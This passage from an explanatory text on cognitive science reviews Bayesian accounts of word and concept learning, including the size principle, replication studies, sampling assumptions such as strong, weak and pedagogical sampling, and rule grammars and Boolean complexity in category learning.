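To make numerical predictions, Xu and Tenenbaum needed a list of candidate meanings and a size for each. They derived both from the students' ratings of how similar pairs of objects were, on a scale of 1 to 9. Each student made about 400 of these judgements. A clustering program then grouped similar objects and joined the groups into larger ones, forming a tree in which Dalmatians are a branch of dogs, dogs a branch of mammals and mammals a branch of animals. Nearly every group in the tree became a hypothesis, and every other set of objects received a prior of zero.

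The *height* of a group in the tree, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the average dissimilarity of its members. The model uses height as a substitute for size, so the likelihood of *n* examples that all belong to hypothesis *h* is

$$P(X \mid h) \propto \left(\frac{1}{\text{height}(h) + 0.05}\right)^{n}$$

where the 0.05 prevents division by zero. The prior of a group is proportional to the difference between its height and that of the next larger group containing it. This favours distinctive groups, whose members are much more similar to one another than to anything outside. One group in the tree consists roughly of dogs with a lot of white on their bodies. It is slightly smaller than the group of all dogs, so the likelihood slightly favours it, but its prior is less than a fifth as large (0.023 against 0.131). The model therefore prefers "dogs".

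The model's predictions correlated 0.89 with the adults' average choices. Multiplying the priors of "dog", "pepper" and "truck" by ten raised the correlation to 0.99. For the children, the same change lowered the correlation from 0.91 to 0.89. Adults therefore seem to expect a new noun to name a basic-level category, as Markman proposed, while preschool children show little sign of this expectation. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that people acquire it as they learn how others use words.

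The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each is calculated from a dozen averages, and the students rated similarity after the word-learning task, when they were told to consider the same aspects of the objects that had mattered to them in that task. The tree may therefore partly reflect the choices it is supposed to predict. Removing parts of the model is more informative. Without the size principle, its predictions stayed graded after three Dalmatians, and without hypothesis averaging, they were all-or-none after one Dalmatian.

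### Showing the examples one at a time

In 2011 the psychologists John Spencer, Sammy Perone, Linda Smith and Larissa Samuelson proposed that the narrowing comes from comparison. People who see three green peppers side by side can notice fine details that the peppers share, such as a dark patch near the stem, and look for other peppers with the same patch. People who see the peppers one after another have to rely on memory and may remember only a general impression of light green, which also fits a yellowish pepper. On this account, how broadly people extend a word depends on attention and memory, and people don't calculate how probable the examples are.

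Spencer and his colleagues first repeated the adult experiment with 19 people, showing the three examples together. Participants chose 48% of the basic-level matches after one example and 11% after three from the same subordinate category, so the effect replicated. A second group of 20 saw the three examples one at a time, for a second each, in different places on the screen. They chose 31% of the basic-level matches after one example and 53% after three, reversing the effect.

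Another 19 people then saw six examples one after another, all in the same place so that differences would be easy to spot. According to the size principle, six examples should narrow the meaning far more than three. But participants chose 52% of the basic-level matches, compared with 40% after a single example, a difference that could be due to chance. Outside the laboratory, children rarely see three Dalmatians at once, so the narrowing would do little to help them learn real words if it depended on seeing examples side by side.

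### The order of the trials

Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, noticed that the experiments differed in other ways too. Xu and Tenenbaum's students saw the single examples first, whereas both experiments that showed examples in sequence began with the sets of several examples. The studies also differed in whether they grouped trials of the same type into blocks and whether they used the same made-up word in the one-example and three-example trials.

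Lewis and Frank varied all four features across 12 online experiments with 50 adults each. They published the plans for ten of them in advance. The table shows the size of the narrowing in each experiment as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages relative to how much individual scores vary. Positive numbers mean people extended the word less broadly after three examples, and negative numbers mean the reverse.

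| Order of trials | Three examples shown together | Three examples shown one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| One-example trials first | 1.27, 1.20, 1.10 | 1.43, 1.24, 1.27 |
| Three-example trials first | 0.02, −0.02, −0.04 | −0.43, −0.30, −0.18 |

When the one-example trials came first, the narrowing was large regardless of how the examples appeared, but it disappeared or reversed when the three-example trials came first. In an analysis that combined these experiments with the seven earlier ones, trial order changed the effect by about 1.4, while timing, blocking and the choice of word had no reliable effect of their own.

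This is strong evidence against the claim that people narrow a word only when they can compare the examples side by side. Spencer's group had considered trial order and ran two supplementary experiments in which the three-example trials came first, with the examples shown together. They concluded that the effect remained. Yet their participants chose only 25% and 16% of the basic-level matches after one example, compared with 17% and 11% after three. The gap was eight and four percentage points, down from 37 in their main replication. Most of the change was in the one-example trials, as Lewis and Frank also found.

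Lewis and Frank propose that participants did not treat the trials as separate. Someone who has just seen three green peppers and then sees one more may count it as a fourth example and continue to interpret the word narrowly. This explanation keeps the size principle but changes the assumption about which examples people use. One difficulty is that the order mattered just as much when the single pepper came with a different made-up word. Lewis and Frank suggest that participants paid little attention to the words, which the task never required them to remember.

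The small reversal is harder to explain. People might interpret the word slightly more narrowly after the single pepper than after the first three because they count it as a fourth example, but then the same reversal should occur when the three examples appear together, and there the difference was almost exactly zero. The single pepper was also identical to one of the three, and the children Xu and Tenenbaum tested did not treat a repeated object as new evidence. Lewis and Frank suggest, in an account they call highly speculative, that sequences are more demanding and so leave people less certain how narrowly to interpret the word. Only one of their three negative results was clearly different from zero when taken alone.

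Lewis and Frank recommend showing each participant only one kind of trial, to prevent earlier trials from influencing later ones. Xu and Tenenbaum had already done this with the children, so trial order cannot explain why the children narrowed the word's meaning. But the children's examples stayed in view, so their result does not show what happens when examples appear one at a time.

### Could imperfect memory produce the reversal?

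Xu and Tenenbaum's model assumes that the learner has perfect access to every example. Forgetting some examples altogether would weaken the effect but could not reverse it. A learner who remembers only one of three Dalmatians should extend the word as far as a learner who saw only one.

Memory that loses detail is different. Suppose that the learner remembers seeing a dog but not what kind. Both "Dalmatians" and "dogs" guarantee that an example will be a dog, so this memory favours neither. A clear memory of a Dalmatian favours the narrower meaning by the ratio of their sizes. Using the ratio of about four from the adults' choices, and the starting odds that go with it, gives these probabilities after three examples:

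| Examples remembered as Dalmatians | Probability that the word covers all dogs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.16 |

A learner who remembers three Dalmatians only as dogs will extend the word more broadly (0.93) than someone looking at a single Dalmatian (0.76). A Bayesian model with imperfect memory can therefore produce the reversal. Such a learner would also still accept other Dalmatians, as people did in the 2011 experiments.

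However, with these numbers, and if the learner remembers each example independently, the reversal appears only when the learner retains the breed of fewer than about 27% of the examples. Memory that poor is implausible, because the three pictures kept reappearing until the participant finished choosing. Participants in the 2011 study also said informally that they had known the dogs were different examples of the same type. And if showing examples in sequence erased the details, it should also have done so in Lewis and Frank's experiments that began with single examples, but people in those experiments narrowed as strongly as ever. Loss of detail could therefore contribute to the reversal only in combination with some effect of trial order.

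Spencer, Samuelson, Gavin Jenkins and Will Penny published a formal version of the comparison account in 2021. Their model is a dynamic neural field, a simulation in which patterns of activity build up, compete and fade over time. It reproduced the original narrowing and the reversal, and it fitted the data better than a Bayesian model that could use either strong or weak sampling. This Bayesian model was more flexible than Xu and Tenenbaum's, but changing the sampling assumption is different from giving the learner an imperfect memory or counting earlier trials as evidence.

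### Children who know more categories

A learner can notice that three examples are all Labradors only if "Labradors" is among the candidate meanings. Children who know more categories should therefore narrow a new word's meaning more strongly. In *Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children*, Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues (2015) confirmed that the Bayesian model makes this prediction and then tested it. They repeated Xu and Tenenbaum's third experiment with 41 children and asked parents which of the toys' category names, such as "dog" and "Labrador", each child knew.

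As a group, the children narrowed their generalizations after three examples, but only about a third as much as Xu and Tenenbaum's had, and the effect was statistically significant only on a one-sided test. All of the narrowing came from the children with lower vocabulary scores, who accepted 26% of the basic-level matches after one example and none after three. The children with higher scores accepted about the same number after one example as after three.

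Jenkins and colleagues wondered whether some children had failed to notice that the three nearly identical toys were separate objects, so they put coloured tape on two of them and tested 23 more children. The lower-scoring children again narrowed the word's meaning, accepting 6% after three examples. The higher-scoring children accepted 35% after three examples and 25% after one, but the difference was not reliable. Adults know far more categories than any preschool child and still narrow, so Jenkins and colleagues propose that narrowing is present early, fades as children learn more categories and returns by adulthood.

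The first experiment had only about ten children in each combination of score and condition. The second had no new single-example group, so both comparisons relied on the same single-example children. Even so, the pattern is the opposite of what the model predicted. When Jenkins and colleagues gave the model a separate tree for each child, based on the parents' answers, the simulated narrowing increased with the child's score, with an average correlation of 0.82.

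A wrong hypothesis space could explain part of the failure. Xu and Tenenbaum had modelled children with a tree built from adults' ratings, so Jenkins and colleagues asked another group of children to arrange the toys on a table, with similar ones close together. Only 15% of the arrangements followed an adult-like hierarchy, while 43% followed features such as colour. With trees based on these arrangements, the model's average error fell from 0.35 to 0.13, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. The model matched the lower-scoring children closely, but it still predicted narrowing for the higher-scoring children, because under the size principle extra examples from a narrow category always favour that category.

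One possible explanation keeps the size principle but changes the prior. Xu and Tenenbaum note that learners may avoid giving a new word the same meaning as a word they already know. A child who knows "dog" but not "Labrador" could then readily take "fep" to mean Labradors, while a child who knows both words would have less reason to prefer either meaning. Adults also know both words but still narrow the new word's meaning, perhaps because they understand that a puppet with its own language will have its own words for familiar things. Jenkins and colleagues suggest a different addition to the Bayesian model, based on what children know about the forms of words. Researchers could test whether knowing a subordinate category's name stops the narrowing by teaching children names for some unfamiliar subordinate categories but not others, then testing them on both.

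## How the examples were chosen changes what they mean

Adults who saw three Dalmatian "feps" had good reason to narrow the word to Dalmatians only if the speaker had picked those dogs for being feps. If the speaker had instead walked through a kennel that breeds Dalmatians and labelled whatever was there, the examples would have included no terriers even if "fep" meant any dog. *A tutorial introduction to Bayesian models of cognitive development* (Perfors, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2011) gives a medical example. If 80% of the people on a bus are coughing, a new virus may be going around. If 80% of the people in a doctor's waiting room are coughing, that is little evidence of a new virus, because people go there when they are sick.

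In the Bayesian account, this difference belongs in the likelihood, which depends on how someone came to pick the examples. Researchers mostly work with three assumptions:

- **Strong sampling**, the assumption behind the size principle. Each thing the concept covers has probability 1/|*h*|.
- **Weak sampling**, in which the concept affects only the labels. Each of the *N* objects in the world has probability 1/*N* under every hypothesis.
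- **Teaching**, or *pedagogical sampling*. Someone who knows the concept picks examples that will help the learner identify it. The probability of an example depends on what the learner would conclude from it, and therefore on which other concepts the learner has in mind.

*A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) illustrates weak sampling with a speaker who has "cat" in mind, picks an object at random, gets a desk, and says that it is not a cat. Weak sampling can produce negative examples like this one, while strong sampling produces only positive examples.

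### The missing Clydesdales

Under weak sampling, horses of other breeds never change the child's starting odds of 49.5 to 1 for "all horses" over "all horses except Clydesdales". Only a negative example, such as a cow that somebody says is not a horse, can count against "all animals". If the sampling really is weak, a negative example should turn up soon, because 80 of the 100 animals are not horses. But children rarely hear negative examples, and without them a learner who assumes weak sampling cannot narrow the word's meaning.

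Assuming strong sampling when it is false can be worse. In a district without Clydesdales, a child who treats the local horses as random draws starts to prefer the wrong concept at the 38th horse, and by the 100th the odds favour it by about 760 to 1. More examples increase the error because they all come from the same district.

A child who knows that Clydesdales could not have turned up can avoid choosing between these two assumptions by counting only the animals that could have. "All horses" and "all horses except Clydesdales" both cover the same 18 local horses, so their likelihoods are equal and the prior decides between them. "All animals" covers 98 local animals, so three horses are still about 161 times more likely under "all horses." Statisticians call a sample like this *truncated*, meaning that some cases had no chance of entering it. The correction works well, but the child has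 to know what is missing and cannot learn that by seeing more local horses.

### When the learner picks the examples

In a second 2007 paper, *Sensitivity to Sampling in Bayesian Word Learning*, Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people take account of how examples are chosen. All participants ended up with three labelled objects from the same subordinate category. In one condition, a teacher who knew the word picked all three. In the other, the teacher labelled one object, and the participants picked two more themselves and learned that these were also correct. Participants who do not yet know the concept cannot be drawing at random from it, so their own two picks should not count as suspicious coincidences.

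The predicted difference is large. In a later version of the task, each basic-level category had 15 objects and each subordinate category had five. Three examples chosen by the teacher then favour the subordinate category by 27 to 1, while one chosen by the teacher and two by the learner favour it by only 3 to 1.

Both adults and children extended the word more broadly when they had picked the objects themselves. The effect (Cohen's *d*) was 1.49 for the 14 adults and 1.21 for the 24 children. With so few people the estimates are very rough, and the 95% interval for adults ran from 0.01 to 2.97.

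Lewis and Frank (2016), in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated the study five times, four online and one in person. For the first experiment, they recruited 294 adults and analyzed data from 195. They found an effect of only 0.17, which could have been due to chance. Taken together, the five experiments showed the original effect, but it was smaller than in the original study.

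Some features of the first online version may have weakened it. The "teacher" was only a line of text saying that the participant would be shown another wug, so Lewis and Frank added a picture of a teacher in the next experiment. The program also told participants they were right whatever they clicked. To keep the examples the same in both conditions, Lewis and Frank had to exclude 21 people who had picked objects outside the subordinate category. If those people were the most inclined to give the word a broad meaning, excluding them would have made the two conditions look more alike.

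### Infants and squeaky balls

An unlikely run of examples can also be evidence about how someone picked them. Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010), in *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, tested whether infants treat it as such evidence. They showed 130 infants, aged about 15 months, a clear-fronted box of blue and yellow balls. An experimenter took out one or more blue balls, squeezed each to make it squeak, and then gave the infant a yellow ball that did not squeak. Infants who expected the yellow ball to squeak should squeeze it. The ball also had a wooden handle, so they could bang it instead.

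If most of the balls in the box are blue, there is nothing odd about taking out three blue ones. If only a quarter are blue, three random draws would all be blue only about 1.6% of the time, so the experimenter is probably picking blue balls on purpose, perhaps because only those squeak. Let β be the fraction of balls that are blue, *n* the number of blue balls she takes out, and α the infant's initial probability that she is deliberately picking squeaky balls. If all the balls squeak, picking squeaky balls is no different from picking any balls, so the probability of *n* blue ones is $\beta^n$ either way. If only the blue balls squeak, the probability is 1 for deliberate picking and $\beta^n$ for random picking. The evidence that yellow balls squeak is therefore the ratio

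$$L = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{all squeak})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{only blue squeak})} = \frac{\beta^n}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\beta^n}$$

A ratio of 1 means the examples are no evidence either way, and a low ratio means yellow balls probably do not squeak. The ratios in the table assume that α is ½, except in the last two rows, where the experimenter's behaviour showed which kind of sampling she was using.

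| Blue balls in the box | What the experimenter did | Ratio *L* | Infants who squeezed the yellow ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 16 | Took out three | 0.59 | 80% |
| 4 of 16 | Took out three | 0.03 | 33%; 38% when repeated |
| 4 of 16 | Took out two | 0.12 | 47% |
| 4 of 16 | Took out one | 0.40 | 82% |
| 4 of 16 | Took out one and squeezed it six times | 0.40 | 82% |
| 4 of 16 | Shook the box until three fell out | 1.00 | 76% |
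| 12 of 16 | Searched for each of three and smiled on finding it | 0.42 | 73% |

Seeing one ball squeezed six times left the infants as willing to try the yellow one as before, so they were not just copying an action they had seen often. About twice as many infants squeezed the yellow ball when the same three blue balls fell out of a shaken box as when the experimenter had reached in for them.

If infants always assumed weak sampling, the ratio would be 1 throughout and they should squeeze the yellow ball about equally often in every condition. Across the eight conditions, the average number of squeezes correlated at −0.07 with the predictions of this assumption. The correlation was 0.92 with the predictions that assume infants always expect strong sampling, and 0.97 with those that assume they work out the sampling process and the squeaking together. The experiments cannot distinguish between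 the last two possibilities.

A correlation over eight averages is limited support for a particular model, especially when the modeller could have chosen many others. In *The Hypothesis Space in Gweon, Tenenbaum, and Schulz (2010)*, Davis and Marcus (2014) list other hypotheses that a reasonable model of the task might include, and they count more than 7,560 distinct combinations. Gweon and colleagues mention some alternative hypotheses, such as that the three blue balls and one other ball squeak. The differences between conditions are stronger evidence and do not depend on the choice of model, but each condition had only 15 to 17 infants.

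### Partial trust in the sample

A learner can also treat a sample as partly informative. *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization* (Navarro, Dry and Lee, 2012) describes someone learning how strong beer is. The first four beers are two Victoria Bitters, a Tooheys New and a Coopers Pale Ale, all with about 4.5% alcohol. Four independent draws would be good evidence that all beer is between 4% and 5%. But two of these are the same beer and all four are Australian, so they may be only as informative as one or two independent draws. The learner should therefore not be too surprised by Duvel, a Belgian beer with 8.5%.

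In their model, each example is strongly sampled with probability θ and weakly sampled otherwise. If there are |*X*| possible items, the likelihood of an example that fits hypothesis *h* is

$$P(x \mid h) = (1-\theta)\,\frac{1}{|X|} + \theta\,\frac{1}{|h|}$$

so θ = 0 is weak sampling and θ = 1 is strong sampling. A learner might generalize narrowly because of a high θ or because of a prior that favours small concepts, and a single set of judgements cannot separate the two. To estimate θ, an experimenter has to see how far the same person's judgements narrow as examples accumulate within the same range.

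Navarro and colleagues therefore gave 22 students small sets of positive examples, such as temperatures at which a bacterium survives, and asked how likely it was to survive at 24 other temperatures. They then twice added more examples and asked again. The judgements narrowed, but on average the probability given to values beyond the examples fell by only 2.3 percentage points. Students varied widely. Some hardly narrowed at all, with θ close to 0, while others behaved as though θ were 1. Most were in between and closer to weak sampling, although every example they saw was positive. Navarro and colleagues take 0.2 as a typical value of θ.

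They then told 20 other people one of two stories about where the examples came from. In one, a local guide gave an explorer delicious fruit, which implies strong sampling, and in the other, the explorer gathered fruit more or less at random. Judgements again narrowed slightly, by 3.0 points, but the version of the story made no detectable difference to θ (*p* = 0.95). With 12 people in one group and eight in the other, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Navarro and colleagues suspect that the story was too subtle and that a more obvious difference, like Xu and Tenenbaum's, would work better.

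With θ = 0.2 and the 100 animals of the horse example, each horse raises the odds of "all horses" over "all animals" by a factor of 1.8 instead of 5. Three horses raise them by a factor of about 6 instead of 125. The lower θ also delays the mistake about Clydesdales, but only from the 38th horse to the 66th. Any learner with θ above zero, even 0.0001, eventually reaches the same conclusion as one with θ = 1, as Navarro and colleagues show for concepts that are ranges on a scale. This helps if the sample is fair and the learner has years to collect it, as children do with common words. But if the sample always omits the same cases, a learner who partly trusts it reaches the same wrong concept as one who trusts it fully, only more slowly.

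### Examples from a teacher

A hiker who finds a branch across one of two paths will normally ignore it. But if a friend walked ahead a few minutes earlier, the branch may be a signal to take the other path. Lewis and Frank use this case to show how much more an observation can mean when someone intended it to inform.

In a minimal example, there are two objects, *a* and *b*, and a new word means either {*a*} or {*a*, *b*}. The learner considers the two concepts equally likely and sees the speaker apply the word to *a*.

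1. Under weak sampling, the example fits both concepts equally well, so {*a*} keeps its probability of 1/2.
2. Under strong sampling, the speaker is certain to show *a* if the concept is {*a*}, and has a 1/2 chance of showing it if the concept is {*a*, *b*}. The probability of {*a*} is therefore 1/(1 + 1/2), or 2/3.
3. Now suppose the speaker is a teacher who expects the learner to reason as in step 2. To teach {*a*, *b*}, she could show *a*, after which that learner would give the right concept a probability of 1/3, or *b*, after which the learner would be certain of it. If she chooses in proportion to these numbers, she shows *a* with probability 1/4 and *b* with probability 3/4. To teach {*a*}, she can only show *a*.
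4. A learner who knows that the teacher chooses this way gives {*a*} a probability of 1/(1 + 1/4), or 4/5, because a teacher with {*a*, *b*} in mind would probably have shown *b*.

Seeing *a* once from this teacher gives {*a*} a probability of 4/5, the same as seeing *a* in two random draws under strong sampling. A teacher who expects the learner of step 4 will show *a* even less often when she means {*a*, *b*}, so the probability of {*a*} after seeing *a* rises to 6/7. Repeating this reasoning raises it to 8/9 and on towards 1. In the limit, *a* always means {*a*} and *b* always means {*a*, *b*}, so one example is enough to identify the concept.

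Shafto and colleagues write the general version as two equations that depend on each other:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}, \qquad P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) \propto P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Here α measures how strongly the teacher prefers the most helpful examples, and is unrelated to the α in the infant study. At 0 she picks at random from the examples that fit, and as α grows she picks the most helpful ones more often. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1, as in the example above, and repeat the two steps until the answers stop changing. They do not claim that people consciously go through these rounds of reasoning.

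One test of the model used a game in which the concept is a rectangle on a board and the examples are points labelled as inside or outside it. Eighteen of the 73 students first acted as teachers. After an adjustment for area, 87% of the points they marked inside the rectangle were in the corners. After a similar adjustment, 97% of the points they marked outside it were in the band nearest the edge. Either kind of random sampling would spread the inside points evenly, so people do choose examples to be informative.

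Students in the role of learner then saw two points and drew the rectangle they thought was right. Those who believed that a teacher had picked both points from inside the rectangle tended to draw one with the points near its corners. Students who had picked the points themselves showed no reliable tendency to do so. This is good evidence that learners distinguish teaching from weak sampling. The evidence that they distinguish it from strong sampling is less good, because the size principle also favours the smallest rectangle around the two points. None of the students had a real partner, so the experiment does not show how well real teachers and learners coordinate.

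Learners can also draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave children a new toy with several hidden functions and showed them one, either by teaching it or by triggering it as if by accident. An accident is no evidence about the untried parts of the toy, but if a knowledgeable teacher demonstrates one function and stops, there are probably no others worth showing. The children discovered fewer of the other functions after the teacher's demonstration than after the accident. Their inference was sensible but wrong, because the teacher had left out the other functions.

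The word example carries the same risk. If the word means {*a*, *b*} and the speaker picks at random, she has a 1/2 chance of showing *a*. When she does, a learner who wrongly assumes she is teaching gives the wrong concept a probability of at least 4/5, compared with 2/3 for a learner who assumes random draws.

### How well ordinary examples fit

Many real samples are selective even though nobody chose them to teach anything. Suppose a biologist reports five robins that all have a newly discovered substance in their blood. She may have looked for animals with the substance and found that all five were robins, or she may have tested only robins. *Sample selection and inductive generalization* (Lawson and Kalish, 2009) calls the first procedure *predicate sampling* and the second *subject sampling*. If the choice is between "robins" and "all birds", predicate sampling works like strong sampling,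 and five robins count heavily against "all birds". Under subject sampling, no sparrow could have entered the sample, so the absence of sparrows isn't evidence either way. A theory based only on how similar sparrows are to robins gives the same answer in both cases.

Everyday examples often resemble subject sampling, because something other than the concept determines which examples a person sees. Navarro and colleagues mention 17th-century European ornithologists, who had seen many white swans but no black ones, which live in Australia. Observations can also be out of date, come from an unreliable witness or include the same swan several times. A child's examples of "dog" come mostly from a few neighbours' pets and picture books. Engineers collect labelled images to train neural networks, and their collections have similar gaps that depend on where they looked.

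Parents choose some examples in order to teach, but much of what they say to infants has other purposes. In *How words can and cannot be learned by observation* (2011), adults watched silent 40-second clips of parents talking to their infants and tried to guess the word the parent had said at a marked moment. About 90% of the clips were of little help, and 7% were highly informative. The viewers were outsiders and may have missed cues that the child had. Even so, the result suggests that parents don't usually time their words to make the meaning clear. In most of these moments, a learner could not reliably tell what the parent was naming. Strong sampling, weak sampling and teaching all assume that the learner knows which object the example is.

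## Where candidate concepts come from: trees, rules and programs

A learner can use Bayes' rule only to compare candidate concepts it already has. In the examples so far, the modeller listed the candidates: three meanings for "horse", 5,083 sets of numbers, and the branches of a tree of toys. Even 20 objects have about a million subsets, so a child could not hold a complete list and needs a compact way to generate candidates.

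A short recipe can define an infinite hypothesis space. Perfors and colleagues use the example of rectangles on a plane. Four numbers specify any rectangle, two for the position of a corner and one each for length and width. A probability distribution over these numbers then gives every rectangle its prior.

### What a tree saves and what it costs

A taxonomy can also generate candidate concepts. Suppose a learner sorts 16 animals into a binary tree by joining two similar groups at a time until only one group is left. Going from 16 groups to one takes 15 joins, and each join creates one candidate category. The learner then has 15 candidates instead of the $2^{16}$, or 65,536, subsets of the animals.

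If the tree is balanced, each animal belongs to four of these categories, with 2, 4, 8 and 16 members. One example therefore leaves four candidates, compared with 32,768 if every subset of the animals were a candidate. If the second example comes from the other half of the tree, only the category of all 16 animals still fits. If it is the first animal's nearest neighbour, all four still fit, but the size principle favours the pair over the full 16 by 64 to 1.

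A learner who considers only the branches of a tree cannot learn a concept that cuts across them, such as "pets", which includes many Labradors but not all of them. If the learner hears "pet" said of a Labrador, a cat and a goldfish, it will settle on the smallest branch that contains all three, perhaps vertebrates, and conclude that wolves and sharks are pets. Further examples of pets do not correct the mistake. If somebody then says that a wolf is not a pet, no branch fits both that and the earlier examples.

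Tenenbaum and colleagues accept this trade-off. They write that a smaller hypothesis space makes generalization more accurate, as long as the truth lies in or near that space. A tree is a good choice for species, which biologists also arrange in trees, but a poor one for other subjects. People's inferences about the geography of cities fit a two-dimensional space better, and their inferences about abilities fit a single ordered line.

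Structure narrows the candidates just as much in reasoning about causes. Sixteen medical conditions allow roughly $10^{46}$ causal networks without loops. A learner who knows that the conditions divide into diseases and symptoms, and that links run only from diseases to symptoms, has about $10^{23}$ left to consider. Knowing which conditions are diseases reduces the number to about $10^{18}$, still far too many to list. How a learner discovers a domain's structure is a separate problem.

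### A grammar that generates rules

One way to reach concepts like "pets" is to build hypotheses out of features instead of picking them from a tree. A *grammar*, in this sense, is a set of instructions for replacing a placeholder with something more specific until no placeholders are left. Linguists use grammars to generate sentences, and the same device can generate rules for sorting objects. In a small invented grammar, the placeholder RULE can turn into four things:

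| RULE becomes | Probability |
|---|---|
| a single feature | 1/2 |
| not RULE | 1/6 |
| RULE and RULE | 1/6 |
| RULE or RULE | 1/6 |

There are six features (blue, green, yellow, circle, square and triangle), each with probability 1/6.

The grammar generates "blue" by turning RULE into a feature, with probability 1/2, and the feature into "blue", with probability 1/6, so the prior of "blue" is 1/12. To generate "blue or circle", it first turns RULE into "RULE or RULE", with probability 1/6. The first new RULE then becomes "blue" and the second becomes "circle", each with probability 1/12. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a prior of 1/864, so "blue" starts out 72 times as probable as "blue or circle".

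Longer rules are less probable, even without an added preference for short ones, because each extra symbol multiplies the probability by a number below 1. The prior of 1/864 is for only one way of writing the rule. The equivalent "circle or blue" doubles the concept's total prior, and longer equivalents add a little more. "Blue" also has longer equivalents, such as "not not blue", so the gap between the two concepts' priors stays wide.

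Unlike the tree, this grammar can express every category that its features can distinguish, but it gives complicated ones tiny prior probabilities. A learner can still learn a complicated category if enough examples rule out the simpler alternatives.

Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, built a model called Rational Rules on this principle. They wanted to combine the older idea that concepts are logical rules with a statistical account of learning. Their learner also allows for mislabelled examples. If a rule gets *m* of the examples wrong, its posterior is

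$$P(\text{rule} \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(\text{rule}) \times e^{-bm}$$

where *b* sets how much each mistake counts against it.

Suppose each mistake divides a rule's probability by 20. A learner who starts with the small grammar and then hears that a green circle belongs to the concept should still favour "blue", because the label may have been an error. The odds of "blue" over "blue or circle" fall from 72:1 to 3.6:1. After a second green circle, the odds are about 5.6:1 in favour of "blue or circle".

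In this model, as under weak sampling, all rules that fit the examples equally well have the same likelihood. A learner who has seen only blue squares therefore prefers "blue" to "blue or circle" because "blue" is shorter, not because it covers fewer objects.

Psychologists had largely abandoned rules by the 1980s, partly because people consider some members of a category better examples than others, while a rule treats all members alike. Goodman and colleagues reply that a learner who averages over many strict rules will make graded judgements, as in the number game. This explains graded judgements well while the learner is unsure of the rule, but it explains less convincingly why adults who know what a bird is still consider a robin a better example than a penguin.

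### Six ways to divide eight objects

If people's priors favour short rules, concepts with short rules should be easier to learn. Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins ran the classic test of this in 1961, before these models existed. They used objects with three features that each had two values, such as black or white, square or triangle, and small or large. There are eight such objects, and 70 ways to put four of them in a category and leave four out. Many of these ways differ only in which feature has which role, and treating those as the same leaves six types.

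| Type | An example of the category | Ways to make it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Everything black | 6 |
| II | Black squares and white triangles | 6 |
| III | Everything black except the large triangle, plus the large white square | 24 |
| IV | Everything black except the large triangle, plus the small white square | 8 |
| V | Everything black except the large triangle, plus the large white triangle | 24 |
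| VI | The small black square, large black triangle, large white square and small white triangle | 2 |

Type I was the easiest to learn, followed by Type II. Types III, IV and V were about equally hard, and Type VI was the hardest. In Type VI, changing any one feature of an object changes whether it belongs to the category, so people more or less have to memorize the objects.

Similarity alone does not easily explain this order. The members of a Type IV category closely resemble one another, since each has at least two of the features black, square and small, yet people learn Type II more easily. They seem to notice that size is irrelevant to Type II and ignore it. In later experiments with features that are hard to attend to separately, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour, Type II became harder than Types III to V. The advantage of a short rule thus depends on being able to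 pick out the features it uses.

Nearly forty years later, Feldman proposed in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* that the difficulty of a concept is proportional to the length of its shortest formula using only "and", "or" and "not". He measured a formula's length by counting every mention of a feature in it, and called the result the concept's *Boolean complexity*. For the six types he gave lengths of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which match the order of difficulty exactly.

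The match is less exact than it appears. Finding the shortest formula is a hard computational problem, so Feldman used approximate methods, which missed two shorter formulas. The Type III category in the table is the same as "large squares and small black things", which mentions only four features. The Type IV category is "black things that are square or small, and small squares", which mentions five. The corrected lengths are 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10. They still predict that Type I is the easiest and Type VI the hardest, but Types II and III now have the same length, so length no longer explains why people find Type II easier than Type III.

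Feldman's own experiments tested far more types of concept, 41 in all. Participants saw pictures of amoebas with nuclei that varied in shape, size, shading and number. For each new species, a screen showed every possible amoeba, with examples of the species in the upper half and non-examples in the lower half. Participants studied the screen for 10 to 20 seconds and then sorted the amoebas one at a time.

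Performance fell as complexity rose. People also did better when the smaller of the two groups was labelled "examples". Together the two factors explained about half of the variation in difficulty. Within each of the six families of concepts Feldman tested, complexity alone explained between 37% and 98% of the variation. Two of the families contained only three types each, so a very high figure for either of them is weak evidence.

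Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people learn "black and square" more easily than "black or square", although both rules mention two features. Each rule separates one combination of features from the other three. That single combination is the positive one with "and" and the negative one with "or". Feldman's second factor, whether the smaller group is labelled positive or negative, therefore predicts the difference without assuming that people have a special preference for "and".

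Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, found that description length also accounts well for how people learn categories defined over two dimensions, including very irregular ones. But Feldman's amoeba task was not ambiguous, because participants saw every object with its label before the test. The results show that people remember simple categories better. Testing whether people also guess simple categories when the examples fit more than one requires asking them to judge objects they have not seen labelled.

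### Which operations people use

The length of a rule depends on the vocabulary, as in Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue". In the small grammar, "blue or circle, but not both" has to be written as "(blue or circle) and not (blue and circle)", which has a prior of about 1 in 27 million. If the grammar had "exclusive or" as a fourth connective, and each connective had probability 1/8, the same concept would have a prior of 1 in 1,152.

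In *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) used experiments to study the vocabulary people think in. If different vocabularies make different concepts short, then the concepts people find easy, and the mistakes they make while learning, are evidence about that vocabulary.

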